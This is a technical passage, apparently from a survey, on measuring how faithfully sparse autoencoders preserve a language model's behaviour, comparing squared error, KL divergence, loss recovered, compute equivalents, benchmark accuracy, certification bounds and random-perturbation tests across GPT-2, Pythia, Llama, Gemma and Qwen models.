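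The loss increase behaves differently from KL even when the errors are small. With $R$ as the true distribution of the next token, its expected value is about

$$\sum_v \big(p_v - R(v)\big)\,\delta_v + \tfrac{1}{2}\,e^\top G\,e.$$

The linear term, which reflects the model's own mistakes, can be positive or negative. Halving the error halves this term but quarters the quadratic term, so a negative linear term can outweigh the quadratic term when the error is small. This is why small interventions often lower the loss on individual tokens.

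A small enough squared error guarantees a small KL, but a large squared error doesn't guarantee a large one. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) bounds the KL by half the squared length of the logit change, assuming that the change is small. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result in probability, lowers the half to a quarter and removes the assumption. If the later layers can stretch an error $e$ by at most a factor $c$, the KL is therefore at most $\tfrac{1}{4}c^2 e^\top e$. Because $c$ has to cover the most sensitive direction, this bound may be far above the KL caused by the errors an SAE actually makes. It also can't be used to determine which of two SAEs with the same squared error does less damage.

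### Equal error, different information

The matrix $G$ concerns how the rest of the model uses an activation. Interpretability researchers also use activations, often by training a linear probe, or readout, to predict some property of the text from them. Deshpande (2026) proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* that neither squared error nor L0 determines which readouts still work on the reconstruction.

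The proof uses two activations, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. SAE A reconstructs them as $(1.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and SAE B as $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and one active latent per activation. A readout is then fitted separately to the original activations and to each reconstruction by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The target is 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second. With the penalty Deshpande uses in his illustration, the readout fitted to the original activations predicts 0.5 for the first, because the penalty pulls predictions towards zero. The readout fitted to B's reconstructions also predicts 0.5, but the one fitted to A's predicts 0.69. If the targets are swapped, only A matches the original. The two SAEs also tie when Deshpande averages the distortion over all targets, so that average doesn't identify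 which readout each one preserves. He shows that such a pair of SAEs exists for every positive penalty.

This shows that the ambiguity is possible, but not whether it is large in a real SAE. To find out, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small after block 8. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with about 32 active on average. In each pair, one SAE was trained on squared error alone, and the other had an extra loss term that penalised differences between readouts fitted to the original activations and readouts fitted to the reconstructions. The readouts in this term had random targets, so it needed no labelled concepts. Both SAEs in a pair started with the same weights and were trained on the same 100 million tokens in the same order.

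The extra term reduced the readout distortion by 10.6% to 11.4%, and the squared error also fell, by 0.06% to 0.31%. The error could therefore be redistributed to some extent without increasing the squared error. The new SAEs did clearly better on about two thirds of random targets and the ordinary ones on about 9%, with a negligible difference on the rest. In a separate synthetic test, where Deshpande specified in advance which low-amplitude signals mattered, the improvement was larger, at 25.3%, again with no measurable increase in squared error.

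However, the theorem and the distortion measure concern readouts refitted to the reconstruction, whereas the language model's later layers stay frozen. In an extreme case from Deshpande's analysis, the reconstruction rotates every activation in the same way. A refitted readout can rotate its weights to match and lose nothing, but the frozen layers, which were trained on the original coordinates, could produce nonsense. He therefore kept squared error in the training loss and tested the effect on the frozen model separately.

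On 2,048 passages of web text, substituting the new SAEs gave a KL divergence 1.0% to 2.6% lower than substituting the ordinary SAEs they were paired with. But on prompts that test whether GPT-2 can name the right person at the end of a sentence, accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones. The unmodified model gets 99.7% of these prompts right.

This result partly supports squared error. When two SAEs of the same design had nearly the same squared error, their average KL differed by less than 3%, even though one of them had been optimised for something else. On name completion, however, the SAE with the lower squared error and the lower KL was the worse choice in all three pairs for studying how GPT-2 picks out names. This can happen because $G$ depends on the context, so a redistribution of error that is harmless on average web text can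 still move error into directions that matter for a particular task.

### When a few components dominate the error

The opposite problem arises when squared error is sensitive to something of little importance. Suppose one coordinate of an activation has a standard deviation of 1,000 and 99 others have a standard deviation of 1. An error of 10 in the large coordinate is only 1% of its typical variation, but it adds 100 to the squared error. Replacing all 99 other coordinates with their averages adds 99. An SAE trained on squared error would therefore reduce its loss slightly more by removing that 1% error than by learning the other 99 coordinates.

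Massive activations create a similar situation in real SAEs. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction distorts both the FVU and how the SAE uses its latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B SAEs pointed partly along the dominant direction, which left almost none for the rest of the activation. In Qwen, these tokens make up only 1.9% of the text but account for about a quarter of the squared error outside the dominant direction. Even on Qwen's tokens without massive activations, 27 of the 64 active latents pointed partly along the dominant direction.

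Their remedy, which they call bypass, has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean from the training activations and find the dominant direction.
2. Remove each activation's component along that direction and train the SAE on what is left.
3. At substitution, add the mean and the exact component back to the SAE's output.

The later layers therefore receive the dominant component unchanged, and the SAE no longer has to represent it. Delisle and Tan compared bypass SAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs at the middle layer of nine models. In the table below, the two squared-error columns use averages over three to five SAEs per model, while the loss increases come from one SAE of each kind.

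| Model | Variance unexplained, standard (%) | Loss increase, standard (nats) | Loss increase, bypass (nats) | Fall in squared error (%) | Fall in loss increase (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
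| Pythia-160M | 1.03 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.86 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 1.6 | 10.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 34.1 | 43.8 |

Across the nine models, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by a standard SAE barely predicts how much the SAE raises the loss, with a rank correlation of −0.08. The Gemma-2-9B SAE's FVU is 180 times as large as the Qwen SAE's, yet it raises the loss by less. FVU is still a poor predictor when the dominant direction is left out. Pythia-70M has the smallest error outside that direction, at 11% of the variance there, but the second-largest loss increase.

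Within a model, squared error and loss increase both fell every time, but not in proportion. In Pythia-1.4B, a 1.6% fall in squared error accompanied a 10.4% fall in the loss increase, so the errors removed by bypass must have been unusually harmful. Nearly half of the reduction outside the dominant direction came from the 2.9% of tokens with massive activations. Later tokens often attend heavily to these tokens, so errors in them could damage many predictions. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it fits GPT-2 less well because such tokens contributed only 16% of the reduction there.

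The Qwen result is too large to dismiss easily, but the smallest differences in the table, such as the fall of 0.001 nats between one pair of SAEs in Pythia-70M, could be due to chance in training. Bypass also has a slight advantage because it passes on one extra number per token besides the 64 latents. When Delisle and Tan cut the latents to 63 to compensate, the improvement in reconstruction outside the dominant direction shrank by 20% to 32% in three models but was almost unchanged in Qwen. For this check they measured reconstruction error, not the increase in loss. The extra number is also a part of the activation that the SAE doesn't explain, so some of the gain in functional fidelity comes from giving the SAE less to reconstruct.

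How researchers scale the activations can also change which method has the lower squared error. On Qwen, Delisle and Tan compared bypass with whitening, which rescales the activations before training so that all directions have roughly equal variance. Compared with a standard SAE, whitening cut the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4% and bypass cut it by 37.6%. Bypass also reduced total squared error, but whitening made it 2.4 times worse.

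### Evidence that squared error tracks the output

Squared error alone still predicted the damage to the model's output well in the most direct test. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths while holding L0 at 128, substituted each one into GPT-2 small, and plotted KL and loss increase against MSE. Both followed a clean power law, meaning that each was close to $a \times \text{MSE}^b$ for some constants $a$ and $b$, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

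We would expect this from the quadratic approximation if widening the dictionary shrinks the error without much changing its shape. If the shape stayed exactly the same, we would get $b = 1$. Any other exponent would mean that the shape changes too, or that the errors are too large for the approximation, but the MSE still ranks the SAEs correctly as long as this happens smoothly.

The result doesn't conflict with the massive-activations study, because Gao and colleagues subtracted each activation vector's mean and scaled the vector to unit length before computing errors, which removes most of the distortion. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times after this normalisation. The power law therefore holds for a version of MSE that a few huge components can't dominate,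 and it isn't evidence that MSE on raw activations would do as well.

Gao and colleagues also found that the relationship between MSE and damage to the output differs for each activation function. At the same MSE and L0, TopK SAEs did less damage than the other designs they tested. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty may explain part of the difference from ReLU, because it leaves some of the error along directions the SAE has identified as present. Correcting the latents' strengths improved both the loss and the MSE, but closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK.

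The trend broke when the number of active latents was changed after training. Allowing a TopK SAE slightly more latents than it had in training improved the MSE, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. The language model's loss also got worse, but by much less than expected from the MSE. The surplus latents may add error mostly in directions that the later layers hardly use.

The relationship between MSE and loss increase also seems to change across SAEs trained at different L0 values. The Gemma-2-2B results in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* don't fit a single power law. The loss increase fell roughly as MSE^1.9 between L0 values of 19 and 38, and roughly as MSE^1.3 between 38 and 626. Three SAEs are too few to establish a general pattern, but they are a reason not to extend a line fitted at one L0 to another.

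### When squared error is a usable proxy

MSE is a reasonable proxy for the change in output when the SAEs being compared share a model, layer, activation function and L0, and differ only in width. The activations should be normalised, or the error along any dominant direction reported separately. The difference in MSE should also be large. A gap of 1% or 2% between SAEs trained in different ways does not show which one changes the output less. In Pythia-1.4B, a gap of that size accompanied a 10% difference in the loss increase, while in Llama-3.1-8B, a 5% gap in MSE accompanied only a 3% difference in the loss increase.

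Outside those conditions, the comparison needs the substitution test. The test is especially important for new training methods, because changing the loss function is likely to change the shape of the error as well as its size. It is also needed in studies of a narrow behaviour, where the test text should contain that behaviour.

The test takes little compute, so there is little reason to skip it. Deshpande's web-text evaluation used about half a million tokens, while training each SAE took 100 million. MSE is easiest to justify during training. Researchers can substitute a few SAEs from a family into the model, fit the relationship between MSE and KL, and use it to monitor the others. They would need to refit it whenever they changed anything except the width.

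## Judging how large a loss increase is

An SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 nats per token multiplies perplexity by 1.22, but judging whether that is serious requires a comparison. Researchers have compared such increases with the loss increase from deleting the activation, the difference in loss between stronger and weaker models, and changes in task accuracy. These comparisons can lead to very different judgments of the same SAE.

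### Loss recovered

Loss recovered is the share of the damage from deleting an activation that the SAE avoids. If $L_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's cross-entropy, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ the cross-entropy after substitution and $L_{\text{abl}}$ the cross-entropy after deletion, or ablation, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta L}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

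A score of 100% means that substitution leaves the loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raises the loss as much as deleting the activation does. The score is negative if substitution raises the loss more than deletion does.

The denominator depends on what the experimenter replaces the activation with. Zero-ablation uses a vector of zeros, and mean-ablation uses the average activation. The table below uses made-up numbers for a model whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.2 nats after substitution, with two baselines for comparison.

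| Baseline | Baseline loss (nats) | Loss recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-ablation | 13.0 | 98 |
| Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 97 |
| Mean-ablation | 7.0 | 95 |
| A smaller model | 3.5 | 60 |

The SAE and the loss increase are the same in every row. In this example, zero-ablation is worse than giving every token equal probability. This can happen because a model given meaningless activations may assign high probability to wrong tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean-ablation because a zero vector lies far from anything the later layers normally receive. The mean is also a stronger baseline because it already contains what most activations have in common, so the score better reflects what the SAE preserves about the particular token.

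Even mean-ablation is an easy baseline to beat for the residual stream. If every position holds the same vector, whether zeros or the mean, the later layers have no information about the text and make the same prediction at every position. Any SAE that preserves rough information about the topic and the last few words will do much better.

The score also depends on the site. Deleting the output of one MLP sublayer might raise the loss only from 3.0 to 3.5 nats. An SAE at that site that raises the loss by 0.1 nats scores 80%, while a residual-stream SAE that raises it by 0.2 nats scores 98%. A reader needs both the original loss and the ablated loss to calculate the loss increase from a published score.

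Scores near 100% also make large differences look small. Going from 98% to 99% halves the loss increase, but the two SAEs look almost identical on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%. SAEs with similar scores may still share few latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With a zero-ablation baseline, loss recovered was slightly below the reference at 5 million and very close to it at 25 and 50 million. But for one design with about 16,000 latents, only 2% of latents had a close one-to-one match in the reference SAE at 5 million, and 29% did at 50 million.

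The dictionaries were therefore still changing long after the score had levelled off, so a high score is compatible with many different dictionaries. This is one reason *SAEBench* adds tests of what individual latents represent. The 71% is not an error rate for the smaller runs, because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn partly different latents.

### The GPT-4 result

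In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's residual stream, five sixths of the way through the network. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero-ablation. They gave this figure only in a footnote, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a very poor account of its behaviour can score highly. In the main text, they reported instead that GPT-4's loss with the SAE in place matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

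To calculate such an equivalent, a researcher needs a curve relating loss to training compute. The usual approach is to train a series of similar models with different amounts of compute, measure their losses on the same text, and fit a power law with a floor:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

$C$ is the training compute, $E$ is the loss that would remain however much compute the model received, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants. The researcher then finds the compute $C'$ at which the curve predicts the loss measured after substitution. Dividing by the compute actually used gives

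$$\frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{L_{\text{orig}} - E}{L_{\text{orig}} - E + \Delta L}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The main text of the GPT-4 study doesn't give the curve or the underlying losses, but made-up values show how both figures can be true. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 nats, which is 0.5 nats above a floor of 1.5, and $\alpha$ is 0.15. With a tenth of the compute, the model would be $0.5 \times 10^{0.15} = 0.706$ nats above the floor, giving a loss of 2.206 nats. An SAE that raises the loss by 0.206 nats therefore has a compute equivalent of 10%. If zero-ablation gives a loss of 13 nats, the same SAE has a loss recovered of $1 - 0.206/(13 - 2.0)$, or 98.1%.

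The two GPT-4 figures are therefore consistent. Loss recovered compares the increase with the distance to a destroyed model, which is 11 nats in the example, while the compute equivalent compares it with the 0.5 nats between the model and the floor. Late in training, large amounts of compute reduce loss only slightly, so a small increase can cancel the gains from most of the training compute.

The compute equivalent is sensitive to the fitted curve. If the floor in the example were 1.7 nats instead of 1.5, with the same exponent, the equivalent would fall from 10% to 3%. The curve also depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data, since a small model trained for a very long time can reach the same loss with a different amount of compute. The measured loss also depends on the test. Gao and colleagues used 64-token contexts throughout, which they thought might be too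 short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Equal loss doesn't imply equal abilities either. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is likely to be somewhat worse at most things, but GPT-4 with an SAE in one layer keeps all its original weights and could be nearly unchanged on some text and much worse on other text. For the same reason, the 10% figure is not an estimate of the share of GPT-4's features that the SAE found.

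Outside researchers rarely have a compute curve for a commercial model, but they can compare a loss increase with the differences in loss between open models of the same family. On the Pile, the loss of Pythia-410M is roughly 0.3 nats higher than that of Pythia-2.8B, which has about seven times as many parameters. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that replacing four layers of Pythia-1.4B at once raised its loss by 0.138, from 2.260 to 2.398. If the test text is comparable, that is nearly half the difference between the 410M and 2.8B models. The test was lenient, since it used 320 active latents and every SAE received clean activations from an unmodified run. The loss was higher when the SAEs ran in sequence.

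### The same increase in weak and strong models

On a power-law curve, the same loss increase corresponds to a larger drop in compute for a stronger model. The next table shows this for two made-up models whose loss rises by 0.2 nats. The floor is still 1.5 nats, the exponent 0.15 and the zero-ablated loss 13 nats.

| Model | Original loss (nats) | Loss recovered (%) | Compute equivalent (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
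| Weak | 3.5 | 97.9 | 53 |
| Strong | 2.0 | 98.2 | 11 |

The strong model's SAE scores slightly higher on loss recovered, because zeroing the activations increases a stronger model's loss by more. It scores far lower on the compute equivalent. A researcher who tracked only loss recovered as models improved could conclude that SAEs were preserving model behaviour just as well, when they were losing more and more of the strong models' advantage over weak ones.

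KL divergence doesn't solve this problem, because it compares the model's predictions with its own original predictions and doesn't account for the model's strength. A KL of 0.2 nats means the same amount of change in the output for GPT-2 and GPT-4, but not necessarily the same amount of lost computation. Some researchers suspect that the stronger model loses more, because much of any text is easy to predict and a small part of GPT-4's computation may be enough for the easy tokens. This is plausible, but it remains a conjecture because nobody has a way to count the mechanisms that an SAE removes.

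The evidence that stronger models are harder to reconstruct is firmer. Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents at 32 and found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more total latents to reach the same MSE, and that adding latents reduced their error more slowly. An SAE of fixed size would therefore tend to reconstruct a larger model less accurately, and each additional nat of loss would correspond to more compute.

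Loss increases in open models follow model size less consistently. In the nine-model comparison in the previous section, the standard SAE for Pythia-1.4B raised loss less than those for the smaller Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-6.9B. Differences in the activations and in how well each SAE trained can outweigh the effect of model size.

Researchers also disagree about whether matching a strong model's loss is the right goal. Someone who wants to explain how a model completes one kind of sentence, or to monitor it for one kind of behaviour, may not need an SAE that preserves the model's performance on all text. Others object that almost any method can reconstruct activations on a narrow enough set of prompts, so success there doesn't show that the method found the variables the model uses. An account that works only on selected prompts may fail on new ones if the model relies on general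 mechanisms that serve many tasks, but this is less of a worry if the model relies on many separate rules of thumb. It is unsettled which description is closer to the truth, and the answer affects how much a poor compute equivalent should count against an SAE.

### Accuracy with the SAE in place

Accuracy on a task is a more concrete measure of damage. In a multiple-choice benchmark, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens of each option, often adjusting for length, and counts the answer as correct if the right option scores highest. The researcher then repeats the test with the SAE in place and measures the change in accuracy.

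An answer changes only if the reconstruction error changes which option the model ranks first. Accuracy can therefore stay the same when the loss rises a lot, or drop after a small rise if many options were nearly tied. The error can also turn a wrong answer into a right one, by lowering the probability of the wrong option more than that of the right one.

Free writing is a harder test, because every generated token becomes part of the input for the next. If each token had an independent 1% chance of departing from the original, 63% of 100-token answers would depart from it somewhere. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), which compresses passages of text into learned vectors, reports that small reconstruction errors could cause large deviations in generated text but had minimal effect on multiple-choice scores for SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model. The reason for this difference also applies to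 SAEs, although the paper's method isn't one.

In early accuracy tests on GPT-2 small in 2024, the effect of substituting SAE reconstructions depended strongly on the task. The unmodified model correctly supplied the missing last word in 26.6% of 1,000 passages. Substitution in early layers hardly changed this, while substitution in late layers lowered it appreciably. On a test with much longer passages from children's books, accuracy fell from 41.9% to about zero with an SAE in an early layer, but only to about two thirds of the original with one in a later layer. The SAEs had trained on contexts of only 128 tokens, and both their reconstruction error and the loss increase grew rapidly beyond that length, especially in the early layers.

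In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) inserted SAEs at different layers of Llama-3-8B. The table below gives the loss increase on 32-token pieces of web text, how often the model's top prediction stayed the same, and accuracy on three benchmarks. WinoGrande tests whether the model can tell which of two things a blank in a sentence refers to, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag tests whether the model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. One bit is 0.69 nats.

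| Layer replaced | Loss increase (bits) | Same top prediction (%) | WinoGrande (%) | PIQA (%) | HellaSwag (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 100 | 70.5 | 80.4 | 63.4 |
| 4 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 50.3 | 48.7 | 27.3 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 14.7 | 52.6 | 50.2 | 30.6 |
| 16 | 5.4 | 18.1 | 56.1 | 59.7 | 40.3 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 36.2 | 56.0 | 63.5 | 44.1 |
| 24 | 2.6 | 46.6 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 54.1 |
| 28 | 2.6 | 49.6 | 59.2 | 76.2 | 56.2 |
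| 30 | 0.9 | 67.0 | 61.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 |

Random guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and PIQA and 25% on HellaSwag, so raw accuracy makes the damage look smaller than it is. At layer 30, the model keeps about 86% of its advantage over guessing on PIQA and HellaSwag, but only 58% on WinoGrande. Accuracy usually falls as loss rises here, but not always. Layers 24 and 28 have almost equal increases in loss, but accuracy at layer 28 is 5.4 points lower on WinoGrande and 2.6 points higher on PIQA than at layer 24.

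These results are worse than the SAEs would give in normal use. The SAEs were trained with 192 active latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that they could compare different models at the same sparsity. The near-total failure at layer 4 may also have a specific cause, such as poor reconstruction of the massive activation at the first position, but they didn't test this.

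They tested whether late layers do better only because fewer layers remain to amplify the error, by comparing the runs with and without the SAE after each following layer. An error introduced at layer 4 or 8 grew severely within one or two layers. At layers 24 to 30, errors introduced there started small and grew little, so late reconstructions were both more accurate and less prone to amplification.

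Accuracy tests can miss the damage an SAE does to a weak model, because a model that scores near chance has little accuracy to lose. GPT-2 small scored 51.0% on WinoGrande without an SAE and 51.7% with one. Guessing gives 50%, so these scores don't show whether the SAE preserved the model's behaviour. On the same benchmark, an SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2B lowered accuracy from 61.9% to 55.5%, which is more than half of the model's margin over guessing. Benchmark averages also hide differences between subjects, and an SAE that preserves everyday knowledge might still lose knowledge of a rare subject.

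### Chat models and unfamiliar text

An SAE's score on text like its training data may not carry over to the text a user cares about. He and colleagues trained their SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3, which are meant for conversation, but evaluated them on educational web text from the same collection as the training data. Their results therefore don't show how well the SAEs preserve the models' behaviour in a conversation. Even on text like the training data, the loss increase varied sharply between layers. For the residual stream of Qwen3-1.7B, performance after substitution was close to the original in layers 0 and 1, dropped markedly in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually improved, although the variance explained stayed high throughout.

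*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports high loss recovered for SAEs on two instruction-tuned models, measured on a data blend that was about a third chat logs and on Wikipedia articles from outside it. For one of the models, Gemma-2-9B-IT, the SAEs were trained on the base model, so the result also supports earlier findings that such SAEs transfer to instruction-tuned models. The paper's conclusion that the reconstructions preserve predictive behaviour across all layers is stronger than this evidence supports. Loss recovered can be high even when much of the model's training is undone, the paper averages its scores over layers, and Wikipedia is not very unusual text for a language model.

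*Line of Sight* (2025) shows that the score can be badly misleading when the task changes. The study trained SAEs on a model that answers questions about images. On held-out text and images similar to the training data, loss recovered against zero-ablation was about as good as in text-only models. Replacing activations with reconstructions at the image tokens alone reduced accuracy on image questions only slightly. When activations at all tokens were replaced, accuracy fell almost to chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. The researchers suspected that the text in the image-question benchmark differed too much from the SAEs' training data. If so, the loss test didn't detect the problem because its text was similar to that training data.

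### A certificate for the original model

Every figure so far is an average over a finite sample. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also developed a method that turns such measurements into a guarantee about new text. They use the model with the SAE in place to derive an upper bound on $R(M)$, the original model's expected loss on a new sequence. If the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens, they call it non-vacuous and take it as evidence that the SAE preserves enough of the model's predictive behaviour. They make no claim about whether the individual latents are interpretable.

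The procedure is as follows:

1. Run calibration text through the model and collect every latent that is among the 64 strongest on some token. These latents form the pool.
2. On $N$ separate test sequences, measure the average loss $\hat{R}_{\text{SAE}}$ with the SAE restricted to the pool.
3. On the same sequences, measure $\hat{\epsilon}$, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE.
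4. Measure $\hat{\eta}$, the share of test inputs that need a latent from outside the pool.

With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the original model's expected loss then satisfies

$$R(M) \le \hat{R}_{\text{SAE}} + \hat{\epsilon} + \Delta\hat{\eta} + \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2N}}\left(2\sqrt{\ln\tfrac{3}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\ln\tfrac{6}{\delta}}\right).$$

$\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses. Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary before taking the logarithm. This makes $\Delta$ about 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B.

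The first two terms use the fact that the original model's loss exceeds the SAE version's loss by at most the difference between them. The third allows for the worst possible change whenever the pool lacks a latent. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of $N$ independent bounded values is likely to differ from its expected value.

The guarantee assumes that the test sequences are drawn independently from the same source as the future text, and that the experimenter fixed the model, the SAE and the pool before drawing the test sequences. It doesn't cover a change of source, such as from web text to conversation. In a check with artificial shifts, the bounds remained non-vacuous when random tokens replaced 15% of the text, but became vacuous when the text was entirely random.

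For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 test sequences and 95% confidence, the terms are

$$6.206 + 0.915 + 0.049 + 0.748 = 7.918 \text{ bits},$$

compared with 16.97 bits for guessing evenly. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the original model gives a much tighter limit of 5.50 bits, but that calculation doesn't involve the SAE.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also give a stricter version that must hold for every possible pool of the same size at once. They present it as a stress test and concede that ordinary testing doesn't need it, because the experimenter fixes the pool in advance. The next table gives the bounds at the smallest sample at which they found the strict version non-vacuous.

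| Model | Test sequences | Direct bound (bits) | Bound through the SAE (bits) | Strict bound (bits) | Even guess (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 2,000 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

They looked for the crossing point at many sample sizes, so the 95% confidence doesn't apply to it. The models also differ in the layer, the SAE and how the SAE was trained, so the table doesn't show that larger models are harder to certify.

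An SAE can increase the loss substantially and still have a non-vacuous bound. The bound includes the loss increase twice, once within the SAE version's loss and once as the difference from the original. With unlimited test data and a complete pool, the bound is about the original loss plus twice the increase. Llama-3-8B's loss in this test was 5.29 bits, so under those conditions any SAE that added less than about 5.8 bits would have a non-vacuous bound. The bound for the layer 20 SAE was non-vacuous, although the SAE changed the model's top prediction 64% of the time and cut the probability of the actual next token to roughly a tenth of its original value. The bound for the layer 16 SAE was vacuous by less than 0.1 bits.

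The size of the bound can also change for reasons unrelated to how well the SAE preserves the output. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal increased the calibration text for Llama-3-8B from 0.28 to 2.24 million tokens, the bound at layer 30 fell from 12.05 to 7.92 bits, but the loss with the SAE in place barely changed. The bound fell because the extra text filled more of the pool, which reduced the share of inputs that needed a missing latent from 25% to 0.3%.

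One lemma in the proof bounds the average absolute change in loss directly, which makes it more useful for judging an SAE than the full certificate. At layer 30, the measured change was 0.915 bits. With 10,000 sequences, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.23 bits, so the expected change on new text from the same source is at most about 1.15 bits, or 0.8 nats. A researcher can compare this bound with the difference in loss between two models or two SAEs without using the loss of an even guess.

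## Comparing SAE error with random perturbations

Almost any change to an activation alters a model's predictions, so some of the KL divergence after substitution may reflect only the size of the SAE's error. To separate the effect of the error's size from that of its direction, researchers replace the activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction, then compare the two KL divergences. In a March 2024 test on GPT-2 small, reconstructions produced two to four times as much KL divergence as random points. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later repeated the test with more realistic noise and found that much of the gap disappeared, though not at every layer.

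### The random-point test

For an activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, let $\epsilon = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$ be the length of the error. The experimenter draws a unit vector $u$ with every direction equally likely (isotropic noise) and replaces $x$ with $x + \epsilon u$. The random point and the reconstruction have the same squared error, so any consistent difference in KL must come from the directions of the errors.

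The March 2024 experiment used residual-stream SAEs with 24,576 latents, or 32 for every dimension of the activation. The test text was about 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128. The researcher replaced the activations of one layer at a time, at every position, in several ways:

| Replacement for the activation | What it keeps | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE reconstruction | – | High |
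| Reconstruction rescaled to the original's length | Direction of the reconstruction | Slightly higher |
| Random point at distance $\epsilon$ | Size of the error | Much lower, but not negligible |
| Random vector at the same angle to the original as the reconstruction | Cosine similarity | About the same as for the random point |
| Original rescaled to the reconstruction's length | Direction of the original | Almost zero |

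Depending on the layer, the reconstruction's KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times the random point's, and its loss increase was 2 to 4 times as large. The whole distribution of KL values across tokens was higher, so the difference in means was not caused by a few extreme tokens.

For SAEs on the outputs of GPT-2's attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The rest of the residual stream is unchanged, which dilutes both kinds of error, but this doesn't by itself explain why the ratio between them is lower. In a small follow-up that matched cosine similarity instead of distance, random noise at GPT-2's first attention output caused a very large KL divergence. The SAE there reconstructed poorly, so the matching noise was also large.

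### What the controls rule out

SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, partly because of shrinkage. Scaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, which rules out this loss of length as the cause. Scaling the reconstruction up to the original length made the results slightly worse. This may be because the closest point to $x$ along a direction at angle $\theta$ to it has length $\lVert x \rVert \cos\theta$, so a good reconstruction should be a little short. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, stretching it to full length increases the error from 0.436 to 0.447 times the length of $x$. Neither control tests for uneven shrinkage, which weakens some latents more than others and so changes the reconstruction's direction.

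*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares the effects of changing an activation's length and its direction, without an SAE. Giving one token's activation a random direction at its original length caused 2.2 times as much KL divergence at layer 9 as keeping the direction and multiplying the length by factors from 0.5 to 5. The ratio was 3.5 at layer 18 and 11.6 at layer 27. The two changes don't move the activation equally far, so these ratios can't be compared with the ones for GPT-2, but they also suggest that length matters much less than direction.

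Another possible cause was that errors at different positions reinforce one another. An SAE may make similar errors on neighbouring tokens, which would do more damage together than the independent random errors. To test this, the researcher replaced only the activation at position 32 and measured the KL there and at the next 16 positions, averaged over 16,000 contexts. All the KL values fell, but at position 32 the reconstruction's KL was still more than twice the random point's in every layer. The same was true at position 33, except when the replacement was in layer 11. The gap can therefore occur without reinforcement across positions.

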